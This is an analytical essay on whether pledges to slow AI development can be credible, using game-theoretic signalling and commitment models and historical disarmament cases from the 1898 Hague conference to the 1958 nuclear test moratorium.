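In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed how two rivals can build trust by risking something small first, rather than staking everything on each other's good faith at once. The first step must be large enough that an opportunist would rather exploit such a step than take one itself, but small enough that a sincere caller can survive a betrayal. Kydd's main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s.

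The payoff example shows how large such a step has to be. Suppose each side thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other is sincere. If they decided only once, both would race, because 40 percent is below the two-thirds threshold. Now suppose they make a preliminary decision, with payoffs equal to a fraction *s* of those in the main one, and each sees what the other did before making the main decision.

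If a sincere caller holds back in the preliminary decision and its rival is also sincere, it gains *s* immediately (4*s* instead of 3*s*) and 2 later (4 instead of 2), because the two now trust each other. If its rival is an opportunist, it loses 2*s*. Holding back is worthwhile when 0.4 × (*s* + 2) is at least 0.6 × 2*s*, so *s* can be at most 1.

If an opportunist imitates a sincere caller and meets a sincere rival, it gives up *s* immediately (4*s* instead of 5*s*) but gains 3 later by betraying the rival's trust (5 instead of 2). If it meets another opportunist, it loses 2*s*. Imitation is worthwhile when 0.4 × (3 − *s*) is greater than 0.6 × 2*s*, or when *s* is below 0.75.

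The preliminary decision separates sincere callers from bluffers if its stakes are between 75% and 100% of those of the main decision. If its stakes were only a tenth as large, it would attract bluffers as much as sincere callers. People who think the main decision is whether to build superintelligence should therefore expect a delay of a few weeks to reveal little about a caller's sincerity.

Yoder and Haynes recount that Kydd later argued, in 2005, that sincere states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. This is true in the version of his model that they tested, because sincere and opportunistic players gain equally from being trusted later. In the payoff example, the opportunist gains more, and no suitable step exists when the chance that a rival is sincere falls below two in seven, or about 29 percent. Below that point, an opportunist will imitate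 any step that a sincere caller dares to take. This is consistent with Kydd's original condition that trustworthy actors must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. If breaking a promise becomes more profitable as AI grows more powerful, that condition becomes harder to meet.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play the two-step game for money at Purdue University. In each game, the computer assigned each player a type, "benign" or "hostile". Players knew their own type but knew only the chance that their partner was benign, which ranged from one in three to two in three. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those in the second.

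Raising the first-round stakes made cooperation a more reliable sign that a player was benign. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the stakes were lowest, so cooperating was weak evidence, and nearly 85 percent when the stakes were highest. But at the highest stakes, many benign players were too afraid to cooperate. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were in between, as Kydd predicted.

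But the effect was much weaker than in theory. In the model, two benign players always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and odds. In practice, when the odds of a benign partner were only one in three, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Contrary to Kydd's theory, low initial trust was itself an obstacle. The American and Chinese governments start with very little trust, so one well-chosen concession is unlikely to be enough.

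### Do audiences punish broken promises?

Tied hands restrain a caller only if someone will punish it for breaking its word. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost, because it usually comes from the voters or other governments that heard the promise. In the payoff example, the penalty would have to be more than 1 point to stop an opportunist from racing.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to compare people's reactions to leaders in imaginary crises. Leaders who made a threat and then backed down lost support under a wide range of conditions, and they lost more the further they had escalated. Trager and Vavreck objected, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, that this did not establish how the loss compared with the support a leader would lose by going to war. A leader might lose some support by backing down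 and still be better off than by carrying out the threat.

A pledge to slow AI is a promise to refrain from something, so it is more like a promise to stay out of a war than a threat to start one. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested both in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). An American president lost support for threatening to intervene in a conflict and then staying out, but lost less support for promising to stay out and then going in. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, but they doubt that American voters would punish their own government for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain by it.

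Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies*, asked whether audiences care about leaders keeping their word or about the policy itself. Historical research on threats suggests that they care about the policy. Snyder and Borghard (2011) found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for not carrying out a threat. Trachtenberg (2012) examined a dozen great-power crises and, according to Quek, found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

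If the same holds for AI, a company's promise to slow down would have little effect on how the public reacts if it speeds up. A public that wanted AI to slow down would be angry whether or not the company had promised anything, and a public that wanted better products sooner would forgive a broken promise. Opinion polls about AI would then be a better guide to whether a pledge will last than how solemnly an executive made it.

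The surveys and the history may be compatible. If leaders expect to be punished for breaking a promise, they will avoid making promises they might want to break, and historians will find few cases of punishment. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments have preferred flexible commitments, during the Cold War and since, because a binding one could drag them into the wrong war.

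Companies have different audiences from governments, and CSET warns that they may also think about the costs differently. If a company breaks a promise to pace its work, customers who get a better model sooner have little reason to complain, and investors may be pleased. Employees are the most likely to object, since many of them have themselves called for pacing and they are hard to replace. But any audience needs a clear breach to react to, and there can't be one if the promise has no baseline.

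Avoiding a binding pledge is not in itself a sign of bad faith. If a sincere caller binds itself unconditionally and its rival races, it gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by racing too. Even a government or company that cared only about mutual restraint would want to avoid this outcome, which is the equivalent of Reiter's wrong war.

A pledge that binds the caller only while its rival holds back removes this danger. A sincere caller gives up only the chance to race against a restrained rival, which it values at 3, less than mutual restraint. An opportunist gives up the outcome it likes best, so it will refuse the pledge if it can win trust without it and sign if it can't. Refusing a conditional pledge with a serious penalty is therefore some evidence of opportunism, but signing one is only weak evidence of sincerity. A sincere caller might still refuse if it thought its rival could race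 in secret, because it could then end up holding back alone without knowing it.

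## Does a pledge still hold once the one who made it is stronger?

A penalty that would hold a developer to its pledge today may be too small once AI is more powerful. In the payoff example, an opportunist gets 5 points by racing while its rival holds back and 4 if both hold back, so a penalty of 1 point is enough to remove the temptation. Suppose better models later make racing alone worth 50, because whoever gets ahead can dominate everyone else. The penalty would then have to rise to 46. A rival who foresees this has reason to distrust the pledge from the start.

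The same change can turn a sincere caller into an opportunist. A sincere caller values racing alone at 3 and mutual restraint at 4. If the value of racing alone rises above 4, the caller would most like to race while its rival holds back, even if its managers and their principles haven't changed.

### Promises that fail without any deception

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) studies it by assuming that two states know everything about each other's strength and aims. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so some peaceful settlement would always leave both better off. They may fight anyway, because nobody can make them keep to the settlement later.

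Suppose one of the states is growing stronger. To keep the peace, it must offer the declining state at least as much as that state could expect to win by fighting now. Much of the offer has to be promises about later years, when the rising state will be strong enough to take back what it gave. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would like a guarantee but know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can.

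The risk of war depends on how much power shifts at once. Let *d* be the share of the disputed value that war would destroy, and let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when Δ × (1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war would destroy 20 percent of the value, the declining state attacks when the increase is more than 25 percentage points. A single increase of 40 points therefore leads to war, but two increases of 20 points, with time to renegotiate in between, need not.

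Powell compares the problem to a dispute over a contract. Both parties would rather go to arbitration than pay for a lawsuit, but arbitration is useless if the loser can ignore the ruling. Two American AI companies could ask a court to enforce an agreement to slow down, if antitrust law allowed them to make one, but no court could enforce such an agreement between the American and Chinese governments.

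Better information does not solve a commitment problem. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims in 1939, and that this brought war closer because Britain was unwilling to satisfy them. Inspectors could assure a rival that a developer is keeping its pledge and intends to continue, but they could not make the pledge worth keeping after the next breakthrough.

Powell's condition also gives a reason to slow AI development, apart from the risk of accidents. If AI improves more slowly, power shifts less between rounds of negotiation, and promises become easier to believe.

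### Why peaceful aims are harder to show than resolve

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives three reasons why a state finds it harder to convince a rival of its peaceful aims than of its willingness to fight.

The first problem is shifting power. A rising state has to behave well while it is weak, whatever its aims, and a hostile one has every reason to wait until it is stronger, so good behaviour reveals little about its intentions. By contrast, growing power makes threats more believable, because a state that is ready to fight now will be more ready later. In the early 2000s China cooperated with US-led institutions, but a China with hostile aims would have done the same to avoid opposition while it grew. The same doubt applies to a laggard in AI that agrees to a slowdown, and to a leader whose advantage is growing, since rivals will be less able to punish the leader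 next year than today.

Reassurance can also endanger an honest state. A state that cuts its army to reassure one rival is weaker against all the others, whereas a state that really will fight loses nothing by promising to, and the troops it mobilizes as a signal will help it in the war. Honest states therefore limit their reassurances to small gestures, which hostile states can easily copy. Similarly, a developer that delays a model to reassure one competitor loses ground to every competitor that does not delay.

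Yoder also doubts that the public will make up for this by punishing broken assurances. He reports that Takei and Paolino (2023) could not replicate Levy, McKoy and colleagues' finding that the public punishes broken promises to stay out of a conflict. The evidence for such punishment is therefore weaker than the original result suggested, though Takei's 2025 experiment still supports it.

Finally, a rival may not know which issue explains a state's behaviour. In the 1930s Germany claimed it wanted only to unite ethnic Germans, which made its expansion look less threatening to countries that cared about other things. States bargaining over a known dispute have less reason to mislead each other in this way, because each wants concessions on the issue it values most.

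A competitor watching only release dates cannot tell a deliberate slowdown in AI development from other delays. In August 2026, for example, Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June target while the company was losing senior researchers, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

Yoder argues against optimists such as Kydd and Charles Glaser. Glaser has argued since the 1990s that states can show benign aims through arms control, unilateral cuts and a preference for defensive weapons. Kydd held that sincere states can always find a suitable first step, and thought that if reassurance failed, the natural conclusion was that at least one side had been hostile.

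Yoder replies that these models leave out the power shifts that occur when one state grows faster than another. If he is right, a failure by Washington and Beijing to reassure each other about AI would not show that either was an opportunist, because both might be sincere but unable to make the sacrifices a convincing signal would require.

He does not conclude that reassurance is impossible. In models that include shifting power, signals can still be informative enough to prevent all-out preventive war between states with compatible aims, though often not enough to prevent damaging rivalry. The receiver can also make signals more informative. One method is to oppose the rising state to a limited extent whatever it does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly. American limits on chip sales to China could have this effect if they stayed in place regardless of what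 China promised, because China would then gain less from an insincere pledge. The other method is to withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does with its freedom. This would be much riskier with AI, where the equivalent is to let a rival pull ahead.

### A promise not to use AI dominance

Patell and Guest model a case in which the United States is about to gain overwhelming power through AI and promises not to use that power to threaten other states' survival. They call this "restraint" and expressly exclude promises to delay or avoid building powerful AI.

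Their game has two players, the United States and a rival. The United States is either peaceful or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first chooses how costly a signal to send. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States becomes dominant and decides whether to exploit its position. The table gives illustrative values before subtracting any cost of signalling, with the gain from dominance set at 46 to match the earlier example.

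| Outcome | Peaceful United States | Aggressive United States | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| No attack; the United States exploits its dominance | 0 | 46 | −50 |
| No attack; the United States keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the United States signals with a sunk cost, which it pays whatever it does later. An aggressive United States gets −10 if the rival distrusts it and attacks, and 46 minus the cost of the signal if the signal wins the rival's trust, so it will pay up to 56. A peaceful United States will pay only up to 10, because beyond that the signal costs more than the attack it prevents. The aggressive kind would pay any price the peaceful kind would, so the payment reveals nothing about which kind it is, whether made all at once or in installments.

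With tied hands, the United States incurs a penalty only if it exploits its dominance. An aggressive United States gets 46 minus the penalty if it breaks its promise and 0 if it keeps it, so it keeps the promise only if the penalty is at least 46, the whole gain from dominance. With a penalty that large, both kinds of United States make the promise and keep it, and the rival has no reason to attack.

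As with a penalty for racing, the rival still does not learn whether the United States is aggressive, because even an aggressive United States would rather make and keep the promise than be attacked.

Patell and Guest find an exception by changing one assumption. Suppose an aggressive United States fears that the rival might catch up if it doesn't use its dominance, so promising and keeping its word gives it −15. With a penalty of 60, promising and then exploiting its position gives it 46 − 60 = −14. If it refuses to promise, the rival attacks and it gets −10, the best of the three. A peaceful United States makes the promise, keeps it and gets 0, so the rival can tell the two apart.

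In general, this requires a penalty at least as large as the gain from dominance plus the cost of war, here 56. An aggressive United States must also lose at least as much from holding back as it would from the cost of war, here 10. These conditions are demanding, and meeting them does not guarantee peace, because the rival identifies an aggressive United States by its preference for fighting immediately over binding itself.

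### What carries over to a promise to slow down

For either promise to hold, the penalty for breaking it must be at least as large as the gain from breaking it when the temptation is greatest, which may be years after the promise was made.

A counterpart to the exceptional case would be a company so deep in debt that a slowdown would ruin it. It values mutual restraint at 1, an open race at 2, and racing alone at 50. If the penalty for breaking a pledge is more than 48, the company gets less than 2 by signing and cheating, and only 1 by signing and complying. It will therefore refuse to sign, and the result will be an open race instead of a war. A sincere caller will sign, because it gets 4 from mutual restraint, so refusal identifies the company as an opportunist.

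The two promises differ most in when they are tested. A promise about use is tested only after its maker has become dominant, and keeping it does nothing to prevent that dominance. A promise to slow down is tested earlier, while rivals can still respond, and keeping it delays the shift in power that would make it tempting to break. This should make a slowdown easier to sustain, but an undetected breach might give the violator enough power to escape punishment. Patell and Guest warn that a dominant state could stop caring what other countries think of it. Such a state could also disregard a penalty for racing if it came after the race was over.

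The temptation to break a pause can also grow while the pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China and finds that the time each country has to act on the other's secret advance shrinks during the pause. This window is set by how long the follower needs to catch up, which in the paper's example falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years, passing a critical value at month 18.9. Between equally capable countries, the agreement holds only if a country that cheated would need a lead at least as long as the critical window to win outright. A pause that both sides can safely enter may therefore become unsafe before it ends, even if neither has cheated.

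Higher stakes also make the rival more cautious. In the payoff example, a sincere rival needs to be two-thirds sure that the caller will hold back. If the payoff from being left behind falls by as much as the payoff from winning has risen, from 0 to −45, the rival needs to be about 98 percent sure. The prospect of dominance therefore gives the caller more reason to cheat and makes the rival less willing to trust the caller.

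### When leaders and aims change

As the party that made a pledge grows stronger, its leaders may also be replaced or come to want different things, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. They think rivals may expect the change to be for the worse as the party nears dominance, in line with the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely.

In the model, a rival that believes the United States is peaceful today will still attack if the chance of the United States turning aggressive later exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. With the values in the table, it is 10 divided by 50, or 20 percent.

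A modest yearly risk adds up over the course of a slowdown. Suppose a rival is certain that a developer is sincere today and would keep its word while sincere, but sees a 10 percent chance each year that new leaders or owners will turn it into an opportunist. The chance that this has happened is 27 percent after three years and 34 percent after four, just over the one-in-three limit in the original payoff example. A two-year pledge that then comes up for renewal is therefore easier to believe than an open-ended one.

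A change of jobs can quickly leave someone who supports a slowdown without the authority to carry it out, as happened at Google. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. According to Nolan, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over its daily operations and the development of Google's Gemini models, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu was therefore already in charge of Gemini when Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown five weeks later. Hassabis's support may still have influenced Google, but a competitor would have learned more from a statement by Kavukcuoglu or Pichai.

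A company's ownership can also affect whether it keeps a pledge. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced at the same time that he was leaving to start a company. He said that a company that isn't public has room to make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest. Anthropic, by contrast, has been preparing to sell shares to the public.

Type shift especially weakens tied hands. Yoder notes that Fearon, in his 1997 paper, suggested they work less well over many years than in a short crisis, because the leader who made the commitment may no longer be there to suffer for breaking it. Patell and Guest recommend appointing officials with a long record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and continuing diplomacy so that rivals can see whether American aims are changing. Both would help a little. But officials built those records when nobody had such power, so the records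 may not predict how they would use it.

### Why a doubtful rival needs less reassurance

The rival considered so far is certain that dominance is possible and that the United States will achieve it. Patell and Guest regard this as the hardest case and an unrealistic one. A real rival may doubt that AI can make any country dominant, that the United States will achieve dominance, or that it would abuse that position.

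These doubts combine to lower the danger the rival sees. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that dominance is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then achieve it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then abuse it. Multiplying these gives a 6 percent chance of all three, well below the 20 percent at which the rival would attack. If the rival were certain of the first two, the chance would be 40 percent, and the United States would have to halve it to prevent an attack. Under the original doubts, the United States would not have to do anything.

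The rival may also expect American dominance to be temporary. In that case the promise only needs to last until the rival has caught up or gained some other advantage.

Similar doubts make a slowdown easier to sustain. If an opportunist thinks racing alone has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 50 and will otherwise be worth 5, its expected value is 9.5. A penalty of 5.5 is then enough to deter it, instead of 46. But the smaller penalty is enough only if the opportunist has to decide before it knows what racing will be worth. If it can wait until a breakthrough is certain and then race, the penalty must be 46. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that two states have more reason to pause when they are unsure whether superintelligence can be built, or when the winner's advantage over the loser is smaller.

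There are good reasons for doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence, and other writers who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. It adds that policymakers who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that neither the United States nor China would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless.

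But these doubts may no longer hold as AI advances. Rendall and colleagues think that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it could see that its rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. A modest penalty that satisfies a sceptical rival now could therefore become inadequate within months. By then, the country that made the promise would have more to gain by breaking it and less reason to agree to a larger penalty.

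## When did calls for disarmament come before a build-up of arms?

Governments have often called for restraint in building weapons, and some of those calls came shortly before large build-ups. Historians can answer questions about these governments that nobody can yet answer about AI developers, because many of the governments' private papers are now open and their later actions are known.

Each case raises the same questions: Was the caller ahead of its rivals or behind them? What did it offer, and what would it have given up? Could rivals check that it kept its word, and did they believe it? What followed? The table covers some of these questions for seven cases. The 1946 dispute over atomic weapons takes two rows because the United States and the Soviet Union made competing proposals.

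| Call | Caller's position | What it offered to give up | Could rivals have checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1898–99 | Behind | New weapons it could hardly afford | Only by ordinary intelligence |
| Britain, 1912–13 | Ahead at sea | Four large warships, if Germany gave up two | Mostly, since large ships are hard to hide |
| Germany, 1933 | Behind | Weapons a treaty already denied it | Only through inspections that never began |
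| United States, 1946 | Ahead, with the only atomic bombs | Its bombs, at the last stage | Yes, through an international authority |
| Soviet Union, 1946 | Behind, with no bomb | A bomb it was secretly developing | Not under its first proposal |
| Soviet Union, 1958 | Behind | Nuclear tests, but not weapons research | Yes in the air, not always underground |
| China, 1963 | Behind, with no bomb | A bomb it had not yet tested | It left this to a future conference |
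| Soviet Union, 1972 | Ahead once the United States had stopped, but behind in genetics | Biological weapons | No |

These calls for disarmament failed in four ways. Some of those who made them were lying. Others wanted restraint because they were losing the arms race, and others offered terms that would have protected their lead. In one case, rivals did stop testing nuclear weapons but later started again.

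### Deliberate deception

Adolf Hitler gave a speech about peace to the German parliament on 17 May 1933, less than four months after he became chancellor. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and denied it tanks and military aircraft. Governments were discussing general disarmament in Geneva, and the American president, Franklin Roosevelt, had just asked them all to give up offensive weapons. *Peace of World*, a report in New Zealand's newspaper archive Papers Past, records that Hitler welcomed Roosevelt's proposal and declared that Germany had "more than fulfilled her treaty obligations". He also promised to follow only the path laid down by the treaties, and the deputies approved unanimously, according to the report.

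Germany gave up almost nothing by offering to renounce tanks and bombers, because it was already forbidden to own them. Hitler could also benefit from either answer. If the other powers disarmed, Germany would become stronger relative to them, and if they refused, he could say that they had denied Germany equality.

According to another report in Papers Past, Hitler accepted a five-year transition proposed by Britain, so long as Germany was on an equal footing at the end of it. The minutes of a cabinet meeting on 8 February suggest that he wanted the time to prepare for rearmament. He told his ministers that Germany must devote the next five years to making its people capable of bearing arms again.

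In October 1933 Hitler took Germany out of the Geneva disarmament conference and the League of Nations. He still insisted that Germany wanted only equality in defensive weapons, according to the Rotorua Morning Post's *Welcomes Disarmament* (1933). In March 1935 his government announced conscription and an air force, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade.

France had doubted Hitler from the start and wanted promises of security before it would concede equality. After the war, defence lawyers at a Nuremberg trial still submitted passages from the speech as evidence of good intentions. In these passages, published as *Extracts from Hitler's Speech to the German Reichstag, 17 May 1933*, Hitler (1933) asks for the problems of the day to be treated without passion. Historians agree that he meant to rearm, though they still argue about how far ahead he planned his wars.

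The Soviet Union kept up a deception for much longer, under a treaty it had helped to write. After President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, Britain proposed a treaty banning them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The Soviet Union signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

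At the end of 1971, just before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making biological agents if a major war approached, and together they could have produced thousands of tons.

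The Soviet Union could sign the Biological Weapons Convention and keep its weapons programme because the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect. Other governments learned the full scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Moscow up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev made real concessions on other weapons, but he knew about this programme and repeatedly denied that it existed.

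It is harder to establish why the Soviet leaders did this. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that the relevant Soviet documents are still secret, and dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971. He points to the threats the leaders perceived, the way the Soviet military acquired weapons, and the role of scientists. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and biologists who wanted to bring in genetic engineering presented it as a military need. On this account, the programme would probably have grown with or without a treaty.

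Another explanation is that Moscow thought the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg describes an American disinformation campaign in which a double agent told the Soviets, after Nixon's announcement, that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Officials in Washington discovered the campaign and stopped it in mid-1971. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their joint history, thought the false stories might have led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax. But Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the stories did not affect the decision to violate the convention.

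The two conclusions are compatible, since a false report could have increased production of one agent without causing the whole programme. If the Soviet leaders believed the report, they had a defensive reason to break the treaty, but they still lied to their rivals for nearly twenty years.

### Restraint urged from weakness

In August 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited the other powers to a conference on limiting armaments. Econlib's *Part III, Note A, The Czar and Disarmament* reprints part of the invitation, which appealed to all states that "sincerely seek" universal peace. His foreign minister, Count Mouravieff, wanted the conference to stop or even reverse the growth of armaments and to find a way of preventing wars, most likely through arbitration.

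Russia was struggling to keep up militarily, and restraint would have saved it money. Austria-Hungary was introducing rapid-fire field guns, and early in 1898 the Russian war ministry faced a bill of about 120 million roubles to match them. According to a reference article from EBSCO, the finance minister thought a ten-year moratorium could bring the leading military states down to Russia's level.

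Suppose the sincere caller in the payoff example expects to lose an open race, so that the race is worth only 1 to it instead of 2. Racing is then worth 1 + 2*p* instead of 2 + *p*, where *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, and the threshold for restraint falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A weak caller can therefore be more willing to hold back than a strong one, but only until it catches up.

Rivals noticed Russia's difficulty at once. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany thought the tsar wanted relief from a drain on his resources, according to *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy* (Hucker, 2015). The Kaiser agreed to attend the conference but said he would "keep my dagger at my side during the waltz". Many delegates came to suspect that Russia could not afford the new guns, according to 239 Days, a history website.

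The British War Office worried that the conference might be a ruse to weaken the Royal Navy so that other powers could combine against it. It also argued that better weapons made wars shorter, citing 77 years of war in the fourteenth century and only 21 so far in the nineteenth.

The conference met at The Hague in May 1899. Delegates agreed to set up a court of arbitration but did not limit the size of armies, navies or military budgets. European governments went on arming, and Russia adopted a rapid-fire gun of its own in 1900.

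Historians disagree about the tsar's motives. A historian quoted by Econlib thinks that neither Nicholas nor his foreign minister quite deserved a reputation for idealistic pacifism. Hucker traces the invitation to a book by Ivan Bloch, who argued that the next war would be long and would bankrupt the nations fighting it. Istyagin, who worked from Russian archives, emphasises an unprecedented alliance between Russian diplomats and the peace movement, and their shared argument that a world war would be a disaster for everyone involved. Nikolaev and Pavlova (2025), in *Reasons and prerequisites for the Russian initiative*, also take a favourable view, crediting Russian diplomacy with a special part in creating modern international law.

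Both accounts may be right. EBSCO suggests that Nicholas was more idealistic than his ministers, so the call may have combined his fear of war with a minister's concern for the budget. Bloch's warning was also correct, regardless of how much the Russian treasury stood to save.

China called for the abolition of nuclear weapons on 31 July 1963, less than fifteen months before it first tested one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were about to sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. China denounced the treaty and proposed a world conference to prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons. Its leaders had decided in the mid-1950s to develop a bomb, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). They saw the treaty as directed against them, with good reason, since President Kennedy's advisers hoped it would isolate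 China and had considered military action against its programme. The call may have been cover for that programme. It may also have been sincere, because China would have given up only a bomb it had not yet tested, while its rivals would have given up their whole arsenals. Either way, China had reason to make the proposal and could be fairly sure that the nuclear powers would refuse.

### Offers that favoured the leader

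Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, first proposed a "naval holiday" in 1912 and renewed the offer in 1913. In the version that The Spectator (1913) described that October, Britain would postpone four large ships if Germany postponed two. Germany saw this as freezing Britain's lead, although without a holiday those plans would have increased the lead by two ships. Germany had better grounds to object to the exceptions, which left Britain free to count Canadian ships separately and to build whatever the Mediterranean might require. Germany had not rejected every limit. Papers Past's *Limiting the Fleets* reported in February 1913 that Germany was ready to accept a British superiority of 60 percent, and Papers Past's *Britain and Germany* reported that its chancellor asked for concrete proposals in April. The historian John Maurer believes that Churchill earnestly hoped to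 end the race. But Maurer's article for the International Churchill Society (2015) recounts that the German government regarded the plan as nonsense and that many British politicians and diplomats opposed it too. Both countries were still building warships when war broke out in 1914.

The United States had a much greater lead in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. A government committee and its expert advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had drafted a plan for an international authority that would own the raw materials and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have an advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The drafters believed the plan could work, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

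Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal at the United Nations, made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators that no country could veto, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans would give up little early on and could abandon the process partway through.

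Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it would have disarmed first and relied on Soviet promises afterwards.

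Each government was asking the other to give something up first. Suppose a country loses 2 points by taking the early steps, whatever happens later, and gains 3 points if the agreement is completed. It should start only if it thinks the other country is at least two-thirds likely to finish (2/3 × 3 = 2). Neither government was nearly that confident in the other.

Joseph Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Gromyko spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files that show how he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, managed the negotiations. In October 1946 a Soviet scientist warned Molotov that their side appeared to oppose all verification. After the Americans made the same criticism, Molotov suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed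 within two days. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

American motives were mixed as well. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe regards Baruch's plan as a propaganda ploy. Others think he may have toughened it to protect the United States if the Soviet Union broke its word. According to a US government history published by OSTI, American conventional forces were demobilising rapidly while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe, so Washington would not give up the bomb without adequate controls. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating only for propaganda.

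Stalin could object to the plan even if the Americans were acting in good faith. According to a Carnegie Endowment study (2005), it might have locked in the American advantage, if only briefly, when he was close to having his own bomb. Beijing now objects to Amodei's slowdown on similar grounds.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it failed. The combined American and Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, and more than 10,000 by 1959.

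A better agreement may have been possible. A former adviser to the French delegation wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that a 1947 Soviet proposal closely resembled the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries have joined. But Stalin was rushing to build an atomic bomb, so it is doubtful that he would have kept such an agreement.

### Sincere restraint that broke down

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years from November 1958. They had carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere since 1953, and people around the world feared radioactive fallout.

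The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it would unilaterally stop testing nuclear weapons. It gave up little at first, because it had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one. President Eisenhower had seen similar advantages in a moratorium, telling his advisers in 1954 that accepting one could put the Russians "on the spot". But Burr and Montford also describe him as personally interested in ending tests.

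That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of those underground down to five kilotons. The next day Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. All three countries hurried to carry out final tests in September and October. The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after talks on a permanent ban had opened, and Eisenhower (1958) complained about this in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*.

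After that, both countries did refrain from testing, though it was difficult. Their weapons laboratories and generals wanted to test, and the Americans could not be sure that the Soviet Union was not testing in secret. In July 1961, John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that some Americans believed it was.

The negotiators never agreed on inspections. In the early 1960s the United States usually proposed 20 a year on Soviet territory, enough to examine a fifth of the unidentified tremors there, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The Soviet Union usually proposed three. If inspectors chose tremors at random, a government that hid five tests among them would have had about a two-in-three chance of a visit to at least one test site under the American quota, and about a one-in-seven chance under the Soviet quota.

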